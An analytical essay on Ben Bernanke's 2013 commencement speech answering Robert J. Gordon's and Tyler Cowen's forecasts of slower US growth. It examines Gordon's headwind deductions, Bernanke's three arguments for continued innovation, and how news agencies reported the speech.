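# Ben Bernanke's 2013 Reply to Robert J. Gordon's Growth Pessimism

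## Gordon's forecast and how Bernanke restated it

On 18 May 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave the commencement address at Bard College at Simon's Rock, a liberal arts college of about 400 students in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. His son Joel had graduated there in 2006, as Crutsinger (2013) noted in the Associated Press story *Bernanke forecasts gains from computer technology*. Federal Reserve chairmen usually talk about the next few quarters, but the address, *Economic Prospects for the Long Run* (2013), was about the coming decades. Bernanke asked what the future held for the graduates' working lives. He made the answer depend on whether the IT revolution (the spread of computers, the internet and digital communication) would change the economy as much as steam power and later electricity had.

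Some economists thought it would not, and Bernanke set out their case at length before giving his reasons for doubting it. He called them only "knowledgeable observers" in the text of the speech, but a footnote cites as examples a 2011 book by Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and papers from 2010 and 2012 by Robert J. Gordon of Northwestern University, who had quantified his pessimistic forecast.

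### Output per person and output per hour

The dispute involves two measures that are easy to confuse. Output per person is a country's real (inflation-adjusted) GDP divided by its population, and economists use it as a rough gauge of living standards. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, linked them with an identity, a statement true by definition:

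Y/N = Y/H × H/N

Here Y is real GDP, N is the population and H is total hours worked. Output per person (Y/N) equals productivity, or output per hour (Y/H), times hours per person (H/N). At these low growth rates, growth in output per person is roughly growth in productivity plus growth in hours per person.

Labour productivity and output per person can grow at different rates for decades. Between 1972 and 1996, US labour productivity grew by 1.38 percent a year, about one percentage point less than between 1891 and 1972. Growth in output per person barely slowed, to 1.95 percent a year, because hours per person rose by 0.57 percent a year as women moved into paid work and the baby-boom generation reached working age. From 2004 to 2013, productivity grew by 1.33 percent a year, close to its pace in the 1970s and 1980s, but output per person grew by only 0.76 percent a year because hours per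 person fell.

### Three industrial revolutions

At a conference in Groningen in October 2006, Gordon forecast that US output per person would grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2027, down from 1.8 percent over the previous two decades. He repeated the forecast in the 2010 paper that Bernanke cites. In his August 2012 working paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, he went much further. He pointed out that there was almost no growth before 1750 and suggested that the progress since then might be a single episode in human history, whereas economists since the 1950s had treated growth as a process that would continue indefinitely.

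He divided that episode into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing, along with the telephone, motion pictures and much of modern chemistry. Its effects took about a century to spread through the economy, by way of home appliances, air conditioning and the interstate highways. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and continued with the web and mobile phones.

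Gordon argues that the second industrial revolution cannot recur, largely because the improvements it brought have limits. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958 and has not become faster since. Indoor temperature once swung between freezing and stifling, and now stays near 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. The average North Carolina housewife of 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water, and piped water could abolish that labour only once. In 2014 Gordon added that the share of homes with electricity cannot pass 100 percent and that infant mortality cannot fall below zero.

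This is hard to dispute as a claim about those particular improvements, but it does not follow that nothing of comparable size can happen in some other part of life, one that nobody in 1870 would have thought to measure. For that broader claim, Gordon relied on the productivity record. His *Is US economic growth over?*, in the edition the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued in September 2012, puts average growth in output per hour at 2.33 percent a year for 1891 to 1972, 1.38 percent for 1972 to 1996, 2.46 percent for 1996 to 2004 and 1.33 percent for 2004 to 2012. He took this to mean that the second industrial revolution sustained fast growth for 81 years and the internet for only eight. Krugman (2012), in a blog post also called *Is Growth Over?*, accepted the history of three revolutions but thought that the third had only begun to have its effect.

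Gordon predicted that innovation would continue, but more slowly than in its great decades, and that other forces would offset part of its gains. He called predicting an end to innovation a trap and listed people who had fallen into it, including the Western Union managers who dismissed the telephone in 1876.

### From 2.0 percent to 0.2 percent

Gordon called those forces headwinds, and the 2012 paper lists six:

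- an ageing population, as the baby boomers stop working but remain in the population count;
- a plateau in educational attainment;
- rising inequality;
- competition from cheaper foreign labour, which information technology makes easier to use;
- the cost of dealing with energy and environmental problems;
- household and government debt.

He then performed what he called an "exercise in subtraction", starting with the 1.8 percent annual growth of 1987 to 2007, deducting an amount for each headwind, and ending at 0.2 percent annual growth in consumption for the bottom 99 percent by income. Gordon acknowledged that he chose 0.2 percent for its "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700, and then assembled a plausible set of deductions that reached it. Although the paper's subtitle refers to "faltering innovation", the arithmetic deducted nothing for slower innovation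 and assumed that innovation would continue at its 1987 to 2007 pace.

Gordon's February 2014 version is clearer and better grounded. It appeared nine months after Bernanke's speech, but it is the best guide to what Gordon's forecast consists of. It now starts from the 2.0 percent annual growth in output per person between 1891 and 2007.

| Reason for slower growth | Deduction (points a year) | What remains (percent a year) | Lowers average output per person? |
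|---|---|---|---|
| Demography | 0.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Education | 0.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Inequality | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Government debt | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Slower innovation since 1972 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

The deductions vary in quality. The 0.3 for demography is the difference between the long-run fall in hours per person, about 0.1 percent a year, and the 0.4 percent a year that Gordon expected. For education, he rounded down an estimate of 0.27 by the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson. The inequality figure extends the trend from 1993 to 2012, when, by Emmanuel Saez's calculations, the real income of the bottom 99 percent grew 0.53 points a year more slowly than the average. The debt figure, which Gordon called "admittedly arbitrary", represents the higher taxes or smaller benefits he expected governments to need at some point. He still listed globalisation and energy as headwinds but no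 longer gave them a number.

The 0.6 for innovation is the gap between productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year from 1891 to 2007 and about 1.6 percent since 1972. Gordon therefore assumed that innovation over the next 40 years would match the last 40, not that it would slow further. Anyone disputing this part of the forecast as too pessimistic has to argue that innovation will speed up.

The final 0.2 percent applies only to the disposable income, after taxes and benefits, of the bottom 99 percent. Inequality and debt repayment affect who receives income and how much of it they keep, but in Gordon's scheme they do not reduce what the country produces. Without those two deductions, average output per person grows by 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.9 percent a year. The identity gives the same answer when a 0.4 percent annual fall in hours per person is subtracted from productivity growth of 1.3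 percent.

Over 40 years, growth of 2.0 percent a year more than doubles output per person, while growth of 0.9 percent raises it by about 43 percent. Income growing at 0.2 percent a year rises by only about 8 percent in the same time. Quoting 0.2 percent as Gordon's forecast for the US economy therefore makes him seem far more pessimistic than he was.

Bernanke's speech is about innovation and mentions the headwinds only in the footnote, which says that Gordon's 2012 paper discusses them. How much of Gordon's forecast Bernanke was disputing therefore depends on the measure used. Bernanke framed his speech around average output per person, for which slower innovation accounts for 0.6 points of the 1.1-point decline, or more than half. For the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent, the headwinds account for 1.2 points of the 1.8-point decline, so most of the slowdown would remain even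 if optimists were right about technology.

Cowen, the other economist in the footnote, had made his case in *The Great Stagnation*, an e-book of about 15,000 words. He blamed the slow growth of typical American pay since the 1970s on a shortfall in economic growth rather than on widening inequality, the usual explanation, as The Economist's *Stagnation or inequality* (2011) reported. In the words of his subtitle, America had eaten "all the low-hanging fruit of modern history". Cowen explained in a comment under a blog post by the economist David Henderson (2011) that by stagnation he meant slower growth, not zero growth.

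### Bernanke's three waves

Bernanke told the same history more loosely. He described a first wave of innovation from the mid-1700s to the mid-1800s, a second from then until well after the Second World War, and a third, the IT revolution, with roots in the 1940s. His second wave is much longer than Gordon's second industrial revolution, mainly because it covers the whole era in which people put the inventions to use, while Gordon dated only the inventions themselves. The longer span also let Bernanke include antibiotics and powered flight.

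To convey the size of the first two waves, Bernanke cited the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate that US output per person rose about thirtyfold between 1700 and 1970. That is roughly 1.3 percent a year over 270 years, well below the 2.0 percent that Gordon treated as the historical norm, because the span includes a long early period of slow growth. Even Gordon's 0.9 percent, sustained for that long, would multiply output per person about eleven times. The thirtyfold rise is good evidence of what compounding can do, but it has little bearing on whether growth has slowed since 1970, as the pessimists claimed.

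Bernanke said the pessimists expected growth to be "noticeably slower" than Americans were used to, but he gave no figure. He used his own childhood to explain why a reasonable person might believe them.

In 1963 Bernanke was nine years old and lived in a middle-class home in a small town in South Carolina. His family had a dishwasher, a washing machine and a dryer, a car with air conditioning and a radio, and a colour television with garish colours and few channels. They had no internet, cellphones or microwave oven. Heating, cooking and sanitation were much the same as in 2013, and so was flying, except for the security lines.

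Bernanke then went back another 50 years, to 1913, when factory workers put in up to 60 hours a week and farm workers even more. Most urban households and nearly all rural ones had no electricity, so refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines were not in general use. There was no commercial radio, Henry Ford was just starting mass production of the Model T, and regular passenger flights were years away. The change between 1913 and 1963 was plainly greater than the change since 1963, which Bernanke judged to be "quite substantial but perhaps not transformative".

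Bernanke gave life expectancy at birth as 53 years in 1913, 70 in 1963 and 78 in 2013. The gain was 17 years in the first half-century and 8 in the second, a ratio of about two to one. Gordon compared the gains in the two halves of the 20th century, and put the ratio at three to one in 2012 and two to one in 2014.

Life expectancy is an imperfect measure of technology, however. Bernanke attributed some of the gain after 1963 to better nutrition and higher incomes, and some of the low figure for 1913 to poor sanitation and diet. He did not mention that once few infants die, average life expectancy rises more slowly even if medicine advances as fast as before, because saving an infant may add 70 years to a life and saving a 70-year-old may add 10. A slower rise in the average is therefore weak evidence that medical research has become less inventive, though Gordon would call it a ceiling, with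 some justification.

### Kitchens, plumbing and the limits of the comparison

The best feature of Bernanke's comparison is that it uses three dates. A slowdown is a difference between two changes, so it takes at least three dates to show one. Two dates can show only that life has improved, which none of the pessimists denied. Henderson discussed a two-date test in which a person with $50,000 chooses whether to spend it on goods from a 1957 catalogue or a 1997 one. He conceded that someone could choose the 1997 catalogue and still consistently believe that growth had slowed.

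The economist Paul Krugman had made the same kind of comparison with kitchens. In a conversation at the World Science Fiction Convention in August 2009, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross and Paul Krugman talk science fiction and economics*, he said that a modern person would find a 1950s kitchen a little pokey but would know what to do in it. Someone from the 1950s might just manage in a 1909 kitchen, but someone from 1909 would be helpless in one from 1859. Krugman placed the big change between 1840 and the 1920s, earlier than Bernanke's comparison would suggest. Krugman was considering whether a visitor could use the kitchen, while Bernanke was considering how hard and how comfortable life was. Electric appliances made life much easier and more comfortable after 1913 without making the kitchen unrecognisable.

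Cowen took up the test in Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011), where he reported that he cooked in a 1950s kitchen and saw no disadvantage in it. The journalist Megan McArdle objected that kitchens of 1953 had no drip coffee makers, blenders, food processors or slow cookers. A writer at the blog Balloon Juice replied that electric coffee makers of another type were already common by then. The exchange illustrates a weakness of the test, which provides no way to settle disagreements about which items in a kitchen matter.

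Gordon asked audiences to weigh older inventions against recent ones by choosing between two options. With option A, they would keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but have nothing invented since. With option B, they would get everything invented in the following decade, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but would have to carry their water in and their waste out, and use an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. According to Gordon, audiences usually laughed because the choice of A was so obvious.

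The example is a strong argument against ranking smartphones and social media with the great inventions. It is a weaker argument against the IT revolution as a whole, because the person who picks option A keeps the personal computer and the web. It is also a poor basis for forecasting growth. People would give up almost anything before running water because of the total value of having it, but a growth rate depends on how much is added each year, and American cities took some four decades, from 1890 to 1930, to add indoor plumbing.

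Bernanke acknowledged that "my memory may be selective" in making this comparison. His childhood home was also probably better equipped than most at the time. Gordon wrote in 2014 that the major household appliances had reached most American homes only by 1972, and that television made its transition to colour between 1965 and 1972. The economic historian Alexander Field, whom Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution, dated the real spread of the dishwasher to the 1960s. Comparing Bernanke's 1963 home with a typical one of 2013 therefore makes the later change look smaller than it was for most families, and the earlier change look larger.

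Correcting for this would move some of the progress from before 1963 to after it, though much of that progress would still fall before 1972. That fits Gordon's account fairly well, because he thought the second industrial revolution was still spreading through the country until about then. Krugman described the same process in a 2016 review of Gordon's later book, carried by Business Standard, writing that in the three decades after 1940 the rest of the nation gained a way of life that many Americans already had. The case for a slowdown still holds, but 1963 is too early a date for its start.

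Bernanke's comparison of middle-class homes also leaves out work, where computers had their greatest effect. Between 1970 and 2000, American offices replaced rooms of clerks at electric typewriters with personal computers connected to the web. Gordon wrote that this "utterly changed" offices, while life at home had hardly changed since the 1950s. Output per hour does include office work, and Gordon saw the internet's effect in its faster growth from 1996 to 2004 but found no sign of it in the next nine years.

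## Bernanke's three arguments for continued innovation

Bernanke began his reply to the pessimists with a line he credited to the baseball player Yogi Berra, that it is tough to make predictions, especially about the future. He gave three reasons the pessimists might be wrong but made no growth forecast of his own. Each reason weakens Gordon's forecast only to the extent that it suggests innovation will be faster than in the past 40 years.

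### Technology is hard to forecast

Bernanke argued that forecasts of innovation are often "wildly wrong" because innovation involves ideas that nobody has had yet. He thought it safe to predict that people will keep innovating and that others will keep forecasting the end of innovation.

Bernanke's second argument drew on the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) complained of "a bad attack of economic pessimism" and of the common opinion that the great progress of the 19th century was over. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Bernanke thought this prediction looked "pretty good", because US income per person in 2013 was roughly six times its 1930 level. Bernanke's quotation from Keynes stops just before the words "at any rate in Great Britain".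 The pessimists Keynes described were worried mainly about Britain, and they thought prosperity more likely to fall than rise over the next decade, a gloomier view than Gordon's.

Growth by a factor of m over T years equals an average annual rate of m^(1/T) − 1. Keynes's range of fourfold to eightfold growth in a century is therefore 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. A sixfold rise over the 83 years from 1930 to 2013 is about 2.2 percent a year, slightly above the top of that range.

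That is also close to the 2.0 percent that Gordon gives for 1891 to 2007, and the two men agree about past growth. Keynes's prediction doesn't support either man's view of future growth. If output per person grew by 2.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2030, it would reach about 8.4 times its 1930 level. At Gordon's 0.9 percent, it would reach about 7 times that level, and Keynes would be right by a wider margin.

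Keynes was also forecasting income, not inventions. He noted that American factory output per head had risen 40 percent between 1919 and 1925 and that technical efficiency in Europe was improving by more than 1 percent a year, and he relied on compound growth for the rest. He wrote that the result would not be surprising "even in the light of our present knowledge". This is a good argument against despairing in a slump, but an odd one for the view that the future is unknowable, because Keynes, roughly like Gordon, extended a growth rate from the recent past.

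Keynes expected people to take much of the gain as leisure, and suggested a 15-hour week. Gordon remarked in 2014 that "we are still waiting" for it. Gordon was answering the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who had cited Keynes's essay without mentioning working hours, but Bernanke did not mention them either. The omission matters because working longer hours than Keynes expected helped make his income forecast come true. With the output per hour of 2013 and a 15-hour week instead of a week of about 40 hours, income per person would have been only a little over twice its 1930 level.

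Mokyr had also written that economic historians should avoid making predictions. Gordon replied that people had often foreseen technology decades ahead, and gave five cases:

- In 1863 Jules Verne imagined the Paris of 1960, with rapid transit on viaducts, cars with gas combustion engines and street lights connected by underground wires.
- In 1875, by Gordon's account, the diaries of Edison, Bell and Benz were full of speculation that electric light, the telephone and a light petrol engine were almost within reach.
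- In 1900 a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted refrigerators, ready-cooked meals, cars cheaper than horses, and hot and cold air from spigots. He also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs.
- In 1939 exhibitors at the New York World's Fair showed television, air conditioning, superhighways and something very like the kitchen of the 1950s.
- In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in an essay that the *New York Times* turned down, warned that new machines could leave routine factory workers "not worth hiring at any price".

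Gordon picked these cases knowing how they had turned out. A reader of the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900 could not have known that its prediction about refrigerators would prove right and its prediction about strawberries wrong. The inventors of 1875 and the exhibitors of 1939 were largely describing things they were already building. Gordon concedes the most awkward exception, which is that nobody at the 1939 fair foresaw the computer. He acknowledges that the "entire electronics and digital revolutions", the third of his three industrial revolutions, came as a surprise.

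This weakens his growth forecast less than it may seem to. Productivity growth since 1972 includes whatever the unforeseen computer contributed, so a forecast that extends it already allows for another surprise of about that size. Not knowing what will be invented means that growth could turn out well above or well below Gordon's forecast. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence, including his, but not to expect faster growth.

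### Early days for computing and biotechnology

Bernanke's second argument does point to faster growth. He said that the consequences of an invention are as hard to predict as the invention itself, and that the IT revolution may still be in its early days. Computing speed and memory had increased many times over in the more than 30 years since the first personal computers, yet commercial applications had "only scratched the surface". His main example was medicine, where better record systems, surgical robots, artificial intelligence in diagnosis, and treatments tailored to a patient's genes might together bring "another jump in life expectancy". He mentioned clean energy, electric cars, communications and robotics more briefly.

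Bernanke cited Baily, Manyika and Gupta (2013), of the Brookings Institution and McKinsey, on health records. *U.S. Productivity Growth* reported a McKinsey estimate that better use of data could eventually be worth over $300 billion a year to American health care and add nearly 0.7 percentage points a year to the sector's productivity growth. Health spending was roughly a sixth of US GDP, so the whole economy would gain a little over 0.1 points a year, about a fifth of the 0.6 that Gordon deducts for slower innovation. That is a large gain from one use of computers in one sector, but it is an estimate of what was possible. The only hospital result the paper describes is from a 20-bed unit, where a new prescribing system cut harmful drug events by 41 percent.

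Baily and colleagues argued that malpractice suits, poor regulation and Medicare payments based on costs had kept hospitals from doing this already. They thought that reforms under way in 2013 were starting to fix the incentives, and they took the long neglect as good news because it left so much to gain. The neglect is also a warning that such opportunities may stay unused. In construction, another sector where they saw large opportunities, they reported no measured gain in labour productivity for 20 years.

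Their optimism about energy came from shale gas and oil, whereas Bernanke spoke of wind, wave and solar power. Gordon accepted in 2014 that cheap gas was a benefit, but thought it would mainly offset higher oil prices. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), he added that solar panels and wind towers save labour in generating electricity but not in distributing it.

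Bernanke did not cite Gordon's (2013) reply to Baily and colleagues, which appeared in the same issue of the journal and was also called *U.S. Productivity Growth*. Gordon agreed with them about manufacturing, where they expected much from cheap robots, 3D printing and networked sensors. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 2.46 percent a year from 1948 to 1972 and by 2.52 percent from 2004 to 2011, and never slowed in between. In the rest of the economy, growth fell from 2.95 to 1.47 percent.

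Manufacturing had become too small for its productivity gains to raise national growth much. Its share of employment fell from 30 percent in 1953 to 8 percent in 2011, and its share of GDP at current prices fell from 28 to 12 percent. With a 12 percent share, an extra percentage point of productivity growth in manufacturing adds only 0.12 points to the national rate. Gordon called this "a magnificent ballet on a shrinking stage". Fast productivity growth itself contributes to the shrinking, because it lowers the prices of manufactured goods and therefore the sector's share of GDP. Any other sector that computers transform could shrink in the same way.

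Francis Collins, Bernanke's source on genetic medicine, was more cautious than Bernanke was in the speech. Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, reported in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that the cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. He had helped find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, which took several laboratories years of work and an estimated $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could find it in a few days. But he described the consequences for clinical medicine so far as "modest" and said the Human Genome Project had not directly affected the health care of most people.

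Collins was not discouraged, because of what he called the First Law of Technology, which says that people invariably overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. Bernanke repeated the idea and credited it to historians of science. It is a rule of thumb that is convenient for believers, who can attribute any disappointment to the short term. It fits electricity well but not the flying car, one of Gordon's examples of an invention that people confidently expected and never got.

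Gordon wrote in 2014 that the genome had "already proved to be disappointing". He pointed out that antibiotics, the polio vaccine, chemotherapy and radiation treatment all date from between 1940 and 1980, and that new drugs were costing more and achieving less. He also expected medicine to advance faster against physical illness than against dementia, so that longer lives would bring a growing burden of care. He judged the genome too soon, given his own view that the second industrial revolution took a century to spread. His criticism of new drugs was better supported, since Collins himself listed long timelines, high failure rates and "exorbitant costs".

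Gordon's answers on robots and data vary in quality. General Motors had introduced industrial robots in 1961, so he was unimpressed by Baxter, a $25,000 robot that could work beside people but had to be carried to its demonstration in a suitcase. Robots in 2014 were confined to narrow tasks, but that was weak evidence of how long they would remain so. He also argued that companies mostly used big data to take customers from one another, which adds nothing to total output. This is a fair criticism of airline loyalty schemes, but Baily and colleagues had written about product development, where McKinsey estimated that data analysis could cut costs by 20 to 50 percent. On AI in diagnosis, Gordon observed in 2018, before the AI systems of the 2020s, that computers were mainly working alongside radiologists and not replacing them.

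Gordon's evidence on prices is more directly relevant to Bernanke's claim about computing speed and memory. Adjusted for performance, the price of information and communication equipment was falling by 15 percent a year in 1998 and by barely 1 percent in 2012. The price of a given amount of computing halves in a little over four years at the first rate and in about 70 years at the second. The comparison depends heavily on how well statisticians adjust for performance. If they missed improvements in quality, computing was getting cheaper faster than the figures suggest.

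Whether 2013 counts as "early days" depends on the starting date. Edison began supplying power to lower Manhattan in 1882, and American factories made most of their switch to electricity between 1915 and 1929. Bernanke counted from the first personal computers, a little over 30 years before his speech. The same number of years after 1882 is about 1915. Gordon counted from about 1960, which makes 2013 equivalent to 1935, when, by Gordon's own account, electricity still had decades of gains ahead.

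The analogy therefore favours Bernanke, but it does not prove him right. Gordon thought the computer had already delivered its productivity gains in the fast growth of 1996 to 2004. The nine years of slow growth that followed were consistent with his view, but also with the view that computers would bring further gains.

### More researchers and larger markets

Bernanke's last argument was that the pessimists may underrate the forces that generate innovation. The world was becoming richer and more populous, and China and India were counting on technology for their futures. The number of trained scientists and engineers was "increasing rapidly". Researchers could read and criticise one another's papers almost at once instead of waiting years for a journal, and larger markets raised the reward for being first with a new product.

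He cites a theory from *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) to support this. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. A carpenter can use a measuring tape on only one house at a time, but every carpenter in the world can use the fact that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle. That fact becomes more valuable as people build more houses.

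Jones and Romer write output as Y = F(A, X, L), where A is the stock of ideas, X is physical goods such as natural resources, and L is the number of people. With the same ideas, twice the goods and twice the people produce twice the output, so output per person is:

Y/L = F(A, X/L, 1)

If the stock of ideas is fixed, more people means fewer resources each and lower output per person. But suppose that each person has some chance of discovering something, so that the stock of ideas grows in proportion to the population. L then takes the place of A:

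Y/L = F(L, X/L, 1)

A larger population now makes resources scarcer and ideas more plentiful. Jones and Romer conclude from the long rise in trade, cities and incomes that the benefit of more ideas has decisively outweighed the harm from scarcer resources. By this reasoning, Americans benefit from more scientists in China and India because they can use those scientists' discoveries. Gordon agrees on this point, and in 2014 called innovation "a free good for the world as a whole".

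The equation, however, ties the *level* of output per person to the number of people having ideas. Growth continues only while that number keeps rising, and it speeds up only if the number rises faster than before or each researcher achieves more.

Charles Jones later helped to measure how much each researcher achieves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple relation:

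growth of ideas = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher generates. Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. The rate of doubling has been roughly constant, but they found that sustaining it now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore generating less than an eighteenth as much growth, equivalent to research productivity halving about every decade. They also found sharp declines in other industries, products and firms. Clancy broadly agreed in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this and related evidence.

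In 2018, Gordon used an earlier version of the result to explain why productivity growth had slowed while patenting sped up. The number of US patents issued rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, compared with an average of 17.4 percent per decade between 1956 and 1996. Patents are a crude measure of invention, but one would expect this pattern if researchers were putting in more effort and achieving less.

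There are two reasons not to read too much into the decline in research productivity. First, growth can continue despite it. Chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring more researchers. If research productivity halves every decade, growth holds steady as long as the number of researchers doubles every decade, which is about 7 percent a year. Second, part of the decline comes from measuring progress in percentages, although that is the right measure for a dispute about growth rates. Doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies chip density about a million times, so in absolute terms each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times as much density as in the 1970s.

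Bernanke was right that the growing number of scientists matters, but he did not acknowledge that much of the increase is needed just to keep growth at its current rate. He gave no figure for how fast the number was rising, and without one he could not show that growth would be faster.

Mokyr's version of the argument avoids this difficulty because he expects better tools, such as DNA sequencers, powerful computers and fast search, to make research itself more productive. He wrote that new technology could change life in the "foreseeable future" as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon chose to define the foreseeable future as 50 years and calculated that productivity would have to grow by 6 percent a year, three times its average since 1865. Over a century, the same change would require growth of 3 percent a year, still faster than in any of the four periods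 into which Gordon divides the record since 1891.

### The headwinds

None of Bernanke's three arguments addresses the headwinds, which he left to a footnote. Baily and colleagues, whom he cited as optimists, had called them "real and important". Gordon was partly to blame for the neglect. In 2014 he conceded that the phrase "faltering innovation" in his 2012 subtitle had seemed to put the main emphasis on a future without innovation, and that the headwinds had "escaped notice" at first. He then put them at the front of his new paper. He does not reply to Bernanke there. The critics he answers by name are Mokyr and, at greater length, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose book *The Second Machine Age* appeared in 2014.

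Innovation could weaken some of the headwinds. If better record systems cut health care costs by as much as McKinsey estimated, Medicare would cost less and the government would have less debt. The jump in life expectancy that Bernanke hoped for would instead strengthen the headwinds, unless people also retired later.

Leaving such effects aside, if Bernanke was entirely right about technology, and innovation recovered the whole 0.6 points a year, Gordon's forecast for growth in average output per person would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year. Over 40 years, that is a gain of 81 percent instead of 43 percent. For the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent, forecast growth would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 percent a year, increasing the 40-year gain from 8 percent to about 38 percent.

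Both figures would still be well below the 2.0 percent that Americans were used to. To return growth in average output per person to that rate despite Gordon's other headwinds, labour productivity would have to grow by 2.4 percent a year, as it did from 1891 to 1972, instead of the 1.3 percent he expected. For the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent to grow by 2.0 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by 3.1 percent, faster than its growth of about 2.5 percent a year during the internet boom of 1996 to 2004.

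## How the press reported the speech

Most people who heard of these arguments did so through news agencies, whose reports made Bernanke sound more certain than he was. After setting out the pessimists' case, Bernanke said that "nobody really knows" whether it is right and that there are "some good arguments on the other side". He hedged most of what followed. He said that the IT revolution was, "some would say", in its early days, that its applications had "arguably" only scratched the surface, and that pessimists "may be" paying too little attention to the forces behind innovation.

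### What the agencies reported

Crutsinger began his Associated Press story by reporting Bernanke's view that the pessimists were "likely to be proven wrong". In a longer version, he added that Bernanke expected computers to prove "just as beneficial" to living standards as steam and electricity. Bernanke made neither claim; he asked whether the IT revolution would have effects on that scale but never answered yes. The shortest version of the story contained no quotations, so its readers had only the paraphrase. Bernanke also did not promise that the best technology was yet to come, but NBC News ran a longer version under the title *Fed's chairman tells graduates that the best tech is yet to come* (2013).

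Bloomberg's headline, *Bernanke Says Pessimists Wrong as Innovation Spurs Growth*, went further than AP's story. The article (Matthews and Smialek, 2013) also joined two quotations that were several sentences apart in the speech, so the jump in life expectancy seems to come from better computer systems for health care. Bernanke had attributed it to a longer list of medical advances.

Alister Bull's Reuters report, which The Fiscal Times ran as *Bernanke Big on Innovation's Boost to America*, was more careful. Bull wrote of innovation's "potential" to lift living standards and was the only one of the four agency reporters to quote "nobody really knows". Market News International's report, which The Bond Buyer ran as *Bernanke*, covered the three arguments in order and kept the phrase "some good arguments", though it opened with Bernanke foreseeing "great prospects".

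All four agencies quoted the sentence in which Bernanke said, without hedging, that humanity's capacity and incentives to innovate were "greater today than at any other time in history". The reporters therefore correctly identified which side he favoured, and their main error was about how confident he was. Even this sentence is about the effort and rewards that go into innovation, so Gordon could have accepted it without changing his forecast.

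Two days later, Fabius Maximus' blog post *Ben Bernanke sees the great slowdown in technological progress* (2013) made the opposite mistake by quoting the comparison of 1963 with 2013 and stopping before the three arguments. A reader called Patrick objected that Bernanke had presented both views and hinted that he sided with the optimists. The blogger answered that the "other side" of the debate concerned the future, and that the slowdown of the past 50 years was a fact.

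The blogger was partly right. Bernanke did say it was his own impression that daily life had not changed all that much since 1963, and he did not dispute this in any of his three arguments. But he also said that he drew the comparison to make "the argument made by some economists" concrete, and he never said that he accepted that argument.

### Who named Gordon

Bernanke named Gordon and Cowen only in a footnote, and the AP, Reuters and Market News named neither in their reports. All three reported that some pessimists expected the computer revolution to disappoint, but did not say how slow those pessimists thought growth would be.

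Matthews and Smialek did name Gordon and described his 2012 paper, including two of its headwinds, ageing and inequality. But they wrote that Bernanke "rebutted" Gordon's view, so a reader could think Bernanke had answered the point about headwinds, which he had left to the footnote. They also wrote that Gordon thought US growth "may stall" over the next century. That is close to his figure of 0.2 percent growth for the bottom 99 percent, but too pessimistic for his average figure.

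The reporters had come for news of the Fed's bond purchases, which were running at $85 billion a month to support the recovery. Investors wanted to know when Bernanke would begin to reduce them, and he was due to testify to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on the Wednesday after the speech. According to the Reuters report in The Fiscal Times, economists expected the purchases to continue until later in 2013, and possibly into early 2014.

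Bernanke gave no clue, and the agencies all reported that. ForexLive (2013), a website for currency traders, said in its headline that he had not commented on the economy. Reporters looking for a clue had little reason to look up a footnote about growth over the next several decades. At the hearing on 22 May, Bernanke (2013) returned to the short term, telling the committee that the economy had grown at an annual rate of about 2.5 percent in the first quarter.

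### Mackenzie on kitchens and power lines

The best criticism of the speech came from Mackenzie on FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's blog. In *Bernanke on the death of innovation*, she told readers that Bernanke was talking about Gordon and Cowen, then asked whether his comparison of 1913, 1963 and 2013 didn't "just underscore" their arguments.

The illustration does support their case, as Bernanke intended. He was presenting that case before answering it, so there is no contradiction. But her question does show how much he had conceded. He gave his audience a vivid reason to believe that progress had slowed, without an equally concrete reason to think that it would speed up again.

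Mackenzie also noticed how comfortable Bernanke's childhood had been. His family had a dishwasher in 1963, but she cited a housing survey in which only 41 percent of American homes had one in 1985.

Her main objection was about energy. She argued that vaccines were breakthroughs in their own right, but that cars, electric light and household appliances depended partly or largely on new ways of harnessing and distributing energy. Bernanke's description of 1913 supports her, since he attributed the absence of washing machines and refrigerators to the lack of wiring. If much of the progress before 1963 came from building a power network, better computers may not be able to repeat it, a view close to Gordon's.

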